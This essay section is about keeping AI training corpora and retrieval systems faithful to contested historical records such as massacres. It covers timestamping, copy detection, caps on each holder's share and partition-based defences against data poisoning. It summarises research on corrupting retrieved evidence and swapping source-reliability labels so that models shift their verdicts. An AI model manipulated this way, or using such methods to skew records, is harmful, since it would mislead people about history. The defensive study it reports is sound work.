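A time-stamp shows that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text is true or that its author believed it. A ministry can stamp a false communiqué on the day of a massacre. It can also stamp ten contradictory accounts without publishing them, then later reveal only the most convenient one. A stamped text is therefore more persuasive if it belongs to a complete and regular series, such as everything a newspaper published on a given day.

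For older events, the date on the stamp may be too late to help. If an archivist scans an order from 1975 and stamps it in 2026, the stamp proves only that the scan existed in 2026. Historians still have to examine the paper, the ink and the chain of owners. Stamping such scans now is still worthwhile because it at least rules out changes by anyone who becomes interested later. Haber and Stornetta use the term "tamper-unpredictable" for records that nobody had the knowledge or the motive to falsify until long after their creation. An office that stamps everything routinely will already have stamped the incriminating files by the time anyone knows which ones they are.

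Timestamps cannot restore a record that nobody kept. Haber and Stornetta suggested timestamping a daily log of hashes, which would at least let people tell that a document had existed and was now missing. If the officials in Magadan had kept such a log, researchers could have counted the destroyed Gulag cards but not read them. Laws that require officials to keep records aim to prevent such losses.

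Many changes to records are honest. A newspaper may correct a victim's name or withdraw a false accusation. A hash cannot distinguish such corrections from censorship, because it changes completely whether an editor fixes a comma or an owner replaces "soldiers fired" with "clashes broke out". To find out what changed, someone has to read both versions, so both must have been kept.

European privacy law gives people a right to have some personal data erased, with exceptions for journalism and for archiving in the public interest. An archive may be able to keep the hash of an erased record as evidence that the record existed. But if the record was short, such as a name and a conviction, someone could hash likely combinations until one matched. To prevent this, the archive can add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, and destroy the number when it deletes the record.

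### What a model developer could do

A developer could use these methods without waiting for publishers to sign anything. Common Crawl already stores a hash of each page it collects, along with the address and date. A developer could keep all three with the document through every stage of cleaning and add a second hash of the extracted article, which would change less often for trivial reasons because it excludes menus and advertisements. For the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, SHA-256 hashes would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

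Suppose a newspaper reported in 2014 that soldiers fired on a crowd, and an ally of the ministry bought the paper in 2022. The article's hash is the same in every crawl up to 2022 but different in the 2023 crawl. A developer that removes duplicates as the Olmo 3 team did could keep only the rewritten report. A more careful developer would notice the change, compare the texts and keep the version from before the sale, or keep both with their dates.

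This preference should apply only to copies of the same document. The first reports of a massacre are often wrong, and investigators may establish the death toll only when they open the graves ten years later. A developer that favoured all early text would discard their findings. The developer also has to decide when a dispute began, which is easier for a change of ownership than for a slow political campaign. It could not review every edited page on the web by hand, but it could start with contested events and with publishers that have changed hands.

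A developer could also publish the root of a Merkle tree of its whole corpus. It could then prove to a newspaper that the corpus included a particular report without disclosing any other document. This would provide some of the information missing from the European Union's training summaries. The proof would not show that the developer had trained on nothing else.

### Do models learn which sources to trust?

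Keeping each document's source and date in a database helps the developer choose what to train on. Putting them in the training text might also help the model weigh what it reads, and several small experiments suggest that models can learn to do this.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements linking aliases to people, such as that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage, statements with one tag always agreed with facts elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other never did. In the second stage, the model was trained on new statements, each with one of the two tags, but the data contained no facts that confirmed or contradicted them.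 When answering questions afterward, the model relied more on the new statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. In tests with other models, it became noticeable at about a billion parameters and increased with size.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with named sources. Two outlets gave conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots, and unlabelled examples agreed more often with one outlet than the other. The model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer in every condition tested.

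Two results of the first experiment are worrying for historical records. When one tag was usually but not always reliable, the model absorbed that tag's false statements more than the unreliable tag's true ones. A model might similarly learn to trust a state news agency that is accurate about football, weather and appointments, and then believe its false account of a massacre. In one test, the model also relied more on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, but it did not happen when they combined the two training stages.

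Larger training experiments have mostly measured efficiency. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more from the same amount of data when each document began with its web address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found faster learning with addresses. But in the first study, topic labels worked about as well as addresses, so the benefit may come from grouping similar documents rather than from learning whom to trust. The researchers only hypothesise that models may learn to prioritise useful sources.

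Labels may even do some harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in tests on artificial languages that models trained with labels did worse when a prompt gave little context, but caught up when prompts were longer. Many people ask about history in a single short sentence, so a developer should test models trained with labels on such questions before adopting the method.

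Source labels might also let a model cite the documents it learned from, which would be more direct than tracing an answer's wording back to the corpus. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each training document and then taught a model to give the identifier of the document that supported its answer. This worked on synthetic data without much loss of general performance. It would be harder with real history, where hundreds of documents may support one claim and some are copied from others.

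None of these experiments tested whether labels protect a model against a record holder that rewrites history. Labels could also give power to whoever assigns them. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who swaps the reliability labels on retrieved evidence but leaves the text alone. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the five models tested changed their confidence and their decisions to search further in the way the labels implied. The paper proposes that the evidence should determine the verdict, while labels should affect only how confident a model is and whether it looks for more evidence.

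A single credibility score for each source would be too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that global ratings ignore how a source's credibility varies with the claim. An army gazette may be the best source on an officer's promotion but the worst on what the officer's soldiers did. Developers could avoid some of this problem by labelling documents with facts that outsiders can check, such as the publisher, its owner at the time and the date of the copy.

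## Building a record that no single holder can dominate

Even a developer that knows who published every document can go wrong by counting how many documents support a claim. Counting works only if the documents are independent. Suppose five newspapers each name the person who ordered a massacre, there are only two suspects, and each paper has an 80% chance of being right. If the papers investigated separately, the chance that at least three are right is:

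10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If three of the five papers print one owner's report, that report always has a majority. The majority is then right 80% of the time, no better than one paper alone, and always wrong if the owner lies. Having two papers under one owner also makes the majority less reliable. It is then right 90% of the time, or 51% if the owner lies.

In the Katyn massacre of 1940, Soviet police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners. A Soviet commission blamed the Germans in 1944, and until 1990 official publications in the Eastern bloc either repeated its finding or left the massacre out. Anyone who counted the publications blaming the Germans would have been counting one report many times. The experiments with altered text suggest that a language model tends to adopt whichever account dominates the text on a subject, though it doesn't literally take a vote.

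### Finding copies by their mistakes

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect undisclosed copying between sources. Because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, two sources that make the same mistake probably share an origin, whereas sources that agree on the truth may have found it separately. Editors of medieval manuscripts use similar reasoning to work out which scribe copied from which.

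In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about all five scientists, and the last two copied from the third. A majority vote gets three of them wrong. The method detects that the last three sources share false answers, discounts the copies and gets four scientists right. It then gives more weight to the first source, which now looks the most accurate, and gets the fifth right too.

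The strength of the evidence depends on a few assumptions. In their main test, the researchers assumed that an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. With these values, their formula multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 for each true answer that two sources share and by about 400 for each false answer they share, and divides the odds by 5 for each disagreement.

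Historical disputes often have fewer plausible wrong answers. If only two other generals could have ordered the massacre, a shared mistake about the general multiplies the odds of copying by only about 8. Misspelt names, wrong dates and odd figures are better evidence of copying. They also help with a circular problem: the method requires knowing which answers are false, but people disagree about that when an event is contested. Dong and colleagues' software alternates between estimating the truth and estimating who copied whom until the results settle. An assessor can start with details that nobody disputes.

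The main test used 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. For 100 books whose covers the researchers could check, a majority vote gave the right authors 71% of the time. Allowing for copying between stores raised this to 83%, and the full model, which also considered each store's accuracy and similar spellings, reached 89%. A vote among the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right 58% of the time, so being widely copied is a poor sign of reliability.

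The method is weaker against sources that copy only some of their answers. In simulations with 25 other sources, 1,000 sources that repeated everything from one source could not overturn a single true answer, even if that source was right about everything else. But four sources could do it if one was right about everything else and the other three copied about 80% of its answers and chose the rest at random, presumably because the copiers then looked more independent. Overturning five true answers in this way took more than 700 sources. But when the copiers took only half of their answers from a source that was often wrong, 100 sources were enough to overturn 50 true answers. Newspapers that carry a state news agency's reports alongside their own articles could be similarly hard to detect.

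Comparing every pair of sources across the whole web is also impractical, since a million sites make about 500 billion pairs. It is feasible for the few hundred documents on one event, once someone has extracted their claims.

### What ordinary removal of duplicates misses

Developers already eliminate some of this copying by removing duplicates. *Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024) shows how common copying can be. It draws on 138 million front-page articles that American local newspapers printed between 1878 and 1977. About 32 million of these, or 23%, were copies of 2.7 million stories from news agencies such as the Associated Press.

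Local editors shortened these stories, and scanning added errors, so the copies often look different to software. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022), trained reviewers read every front-page article that 973 newspapers published on four days and grouped those with the same origin. In 19% of the matching pairs, the two versions shared no ten-word sequence.

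The researchers then scored several methods on how well they reproduced the reviewers' groups, with 100 as a perfect match. Hashing, a common way to find near-duplicates in large corpora, scored 73.7. These hashes are meant to match when texts are similar, unlike the hashes that prove a record is unaltered. A neural network the team had trained to recognise reprints scored 91.5.

The better method is affordable for a large developer. It processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, 100 cards would take about five days to process the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates, though the time needed to compare documents would probably grow faster than their number.

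Even a perfect detector of reprints would miss some articles that depend on the same source. If ten reporters attend a ministry's briefing and each writes their own article, software will find ten different texts, but the ministry is the only source for all of them. Someone has to read the articles to see whom they cite.

### What a corpus builder can change

A developer that has found copies can group documents by origin and give each group the weight of one document. This is safer than deleting all but one version, because a local paper may reprint an agency's report and add its own interview with a survivor. Dong and colleagues likewise count information that a copier seems to have supplied itself. The main risk is false matches. If software groups two survivors' accounts because both quote the same speech, the two accounts will count as one.

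A developer can also cap each holder's topic share. The number of a holder's documents it can keep is:

cap × other holders' documents ÷ (1 − cap)

In the earlier example, a publishing group held 200 of 500 documents on a massacre. If the developer caps the group's share at 20%, it can keep 75 of those documents (0.2 × 300 ÷ 0.8) and has to discard 125. The dose experiments give some reason to expect a cap to help, since false text had little effect when it made up a tenth of the text on a subject, but nobody seems to have tested one.

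A cap is most harmful where records are scarce. If one holder, which might be a survivors' association, has 45 of the 50 documents on a killing, a 20% cap leaves one of the 45, and the model learns about the killing from six documents. A developer could instead repeat the other holders' documents, but models are more likely to recite repeated text. Silcock and colleagues cite research in which a passage that appeared ten times in the training data was reproduced about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A cap also requires someone to define the subject and identify the owners for every event. It is therefore more practical to apply a cap only to a list of contested events, and to have a person review the documents when a holder exceeds it.

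Adding archives and languages increases the available evidence, but digitising old documents is slow and error-prone. In one example from the Boston Public Library, older scanning software turned "Mrs. Clifford Prevost" in a 1910 funeral notice into "Mrs. Clifford a eyo". The same kind of mistake in a list of the dead would erase a victim's name. The library and a Harvard group have now used newer software to extract more than 16 billion tokens of text from 1.47 million pages of Massachusetts newspapers (English, 2026, *Historical newspapers dataset released*). The software is free and runs on a workstation, so smaller archives could use it too.

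Correction software can also introduce errors that are harder to notice. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to repair scanned text, and acknowledges that the model can end up rewriting badly damaged pages. It might supply a plausible name that was never on the page. A corpus builder should therefore keep the uncorrected text and the scan.

### Public corpora

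Common Corpus is the largest collection of text that anyone may legally use to train a model. It contains about two trillion tokens, and most documents come with a web address, a licence, a date if known, and the institution that published or collected them. An assessor can use these records to estimate each institution's share of the text on a topic without a company's permission. For a newspaper, however, the institution listed may be a library rather than the original owner.

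Common Corpus also adds variety. Langlais and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus. But they say it is large enough only for small models. They count 14 to 36 trillion tokens in the training data of several large models from 2025, so most developers could use Common Corpus only as a supplement.

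Public corpora are also unbalanced across languages. English makes up 48% of Common Corpus and French another 14%. The 2025 version had 36 billion tokens of Latin, but only 2.7 billion of Arabic and 2.2 billion of Chinese. Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* reports that a later version added material from China, India, Africa and elsewhere. The eight languages with more than 10 billion tokens still included Latin but not Chinese.

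Harvard's collection has similar gaps. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 volumes from the university's library, mostly in English and other Western European languages. They come from a larger collection, about 60% of which dates from 1820 to 1920. A model trained on these books could learn a great deal about a colonial massacre of 1890, but mainly from the side that had printing presses and whose books Harvard bought. The release keeps the original scanned text alongside the corrected version, and flags likely near-duplicates without deleting them, so users can decide what to use. Its licence forbids commercial use, which rules out most large developers for now.

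Copyright also leaves a gap in the record of recent events. The Boston newspapers end in 1930, so they contain no reports of a massacre in 1975. Openly licensed text about recent events comes largely from governments, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and an assessor would especially want other sources for a contested killing by a government's own soldiers. National libraries could help by licensing later newspapers to several developers on equal terms, but publishers would expect payment.

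### Training on separate slices

All these measures reduce a holder's influence without guaranteeing a limit to it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) guarantees a limit by dividing the training data into slices, training a separate model on each, and having the models vote, so that someone who corrupts one slice can change only one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on who ordered the massacre, and 70 name a general while 30 name a rebel commander. Each corrupted slice can move one vote from the general to the rebel, which narrows the gap by two. It therefore takes at least (70 − 30) ÷ 2 = 20 corrupted slices to tie the vote at 50 each. The result can withstand 20 corrupted slices if ties go to the general, or 19 if ties go to the rebel.

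The original method assigns each document to a slice using a calculation on the document's content. Adding or deleting a document affects one slice, but editing one can affect two, because the new version may belong in a different slice. A margin of 20 therefore covers 20 additions or deletions, but only ten edits.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classifiers. The last column below gives the number of training images that someone could add or delete with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

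| Images | Slices | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

More slices allow a larger margin, but each classifier learns from less data and makes more mistakes. With the photographs, which are harder to classify than digits, the extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of a larger margin.

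Assigning documents to slices by content protects against a few planted documents, but not against a large record holder. The publishing group's 200 documents would be spread over about 87 of the 100 slices, far more than the 20 that the vote can withstand. If the developer instead puts everything from one owner in the same slice, the group controls only one vote. Reprints have to go in the same slice as the original, or a news agency would get a vote through every newspaper that carries its reports.

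The guarantee then depends on how accurate the list of owners is, since an owner hiding behind 20 shell companies could get 20 votes. Many slices may also contain nothing about the event. If only 12 owners have published anything on the massacre, the other 88 models should abstain, and even a unanimous vote could withstand at most six corrupted slices.

Partition aggregation is impractical for a large language model. Dividing 36 trillion tokens into 100 slices would leave each model with 360 billion, not much more than the 300 billion that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. All 100 models would also have to run on every question. A better voting method may not help much. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible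 from its data.

Retrieval systems can use the same idea with much less computation, because they divide a handful of search results instead of a corpus. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a system that prompts a model with each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. On one set of news questions, it was right 71% of the time, about the same as an ordinary system, and for 38% of questions it could guarantee a correct answer despite a limited number of corrupted texts. Attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary system succeeded about 10% of the time against this one.

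*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a newer system that combines results from overlapping subsets of the retrieved texts. In the default test, it retrieves eight texts, one of them corrupted, and draws subsets of three. A random subset excludes the corrupted text 62.5% of the time. If a ministry had written three of the eight, only 18% of subsets would exclude all three. The default test is therefore much easier than a search about an obscure village, where most of the results may repeat a single official statement.

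A search tool has to group its results by owner before it counts them, for the same reason a corpus builder does. Answering from separate texts has another drawback for history, because the evidence is often spread across documents. One document may place a regiment in the town and another may name its commander, and a model that reads them separately could miss the connection.

### Agreement between models from different developers

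Agreement among several chatbots is weaker evidence than it might seem to someone who cannot inspect a corpus, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

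Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The leading chatbots, which people are most likely to compare, may therefore be among the least independent of one another.

The study did not establish why this happens. Developers train on much of the same web text, but a misleading question could also lead unrelated models to the same wrong answer. An assessor can use the logic of copy detection. If four chatbots with web search turned off give the same unusual wrong figure for a massacre, they probably learned it from related records. If they all say only that "many" people died, their agreement is little evidence of a shared source.

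Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. If one model gives a death toll of 200 and the others give 12, the assessor has a reason to look for the records behind each figure. It helps to include a model with an open training corpus and one whose developer works mainly in another language.

Shared mistakes also affect audits that use models as judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Three model judges could all approve a ministry's false figure, which is another reason for historians to write the documented accounts.

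### Plurality and false balance

A serious objection to plurality is that it could make settled facts look disputed. If a developer limits the share of text from Holocaust museums and archives and fills the gap with whatever other text it can find, it may give deniers more weight. Models already tend towards false balance, which was a common failure in the HistoricalMisinfo audit.

Plurality should apply to sources, not conclusions. If five independent investigations find that soldiers fired on a crowd, a record containing all five is plural even though they reach the same conclusion. Deniers often copy from one another, and when they do, grouping documents by origin should reduce the weight given to denial. But a cap on each holder's share of the record can still be unfair to an archive that has most of the documents because it did most of the work, so a developer needs to look at what the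 documents contain as well as who holds them.

The Katyn massacre shows why a source's independence and reputation are not enough without evidence. Nazi Germany publicised the mass graves in 1943 and had a motive to blame the Soviet Union, as well as a long record of lying. A system that scored sources by their honesty would have discounted the German account. But none of the letters, diaries and newspapers found on the bodies were dated later than the spring of 1940, more than a year before German troops reached the area. That evidence pointed to the Soviet police, regardless of who had dug it up.

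A good answer about Katyn today therefore states that Soviet police killed the prisoners on the orders of the Soviet leadership. It can add that Moscow denied this until 1990 and that some people in Russia still do, without treating the denial as a second possible account of the killings. A chatbot should present a question as open only if people who have examined the record disagree about it. If historians who have studied the graves and registers of another massacre estimate between 150 and 250 deaths, the answer should give and explain that range. It should not widen the range to include a ministry's figure of 12 unless the ministry can produce evidence for it.

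Someone can examine the historical record and still misrepresent it. The British writer David Irving spent years in German archives and used what he found to defend Hitler and deny the Holocaust. When Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for libel, the historian Richard Evans compared Irving's claims with the documents he cited, and in 2000 the judge found that Irving had deliberately misrepresented the evidence. A developer can't check every footnote in its corpus, but it can prefer accounts whose evidence others have been able to check.

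This rule is hardest to apply when a government controls who may see the evidence. If only its own historians can read the files on a massacre, their matching accounts should count as a single source, and a good answer should mention that the government has not let independent historians see them.
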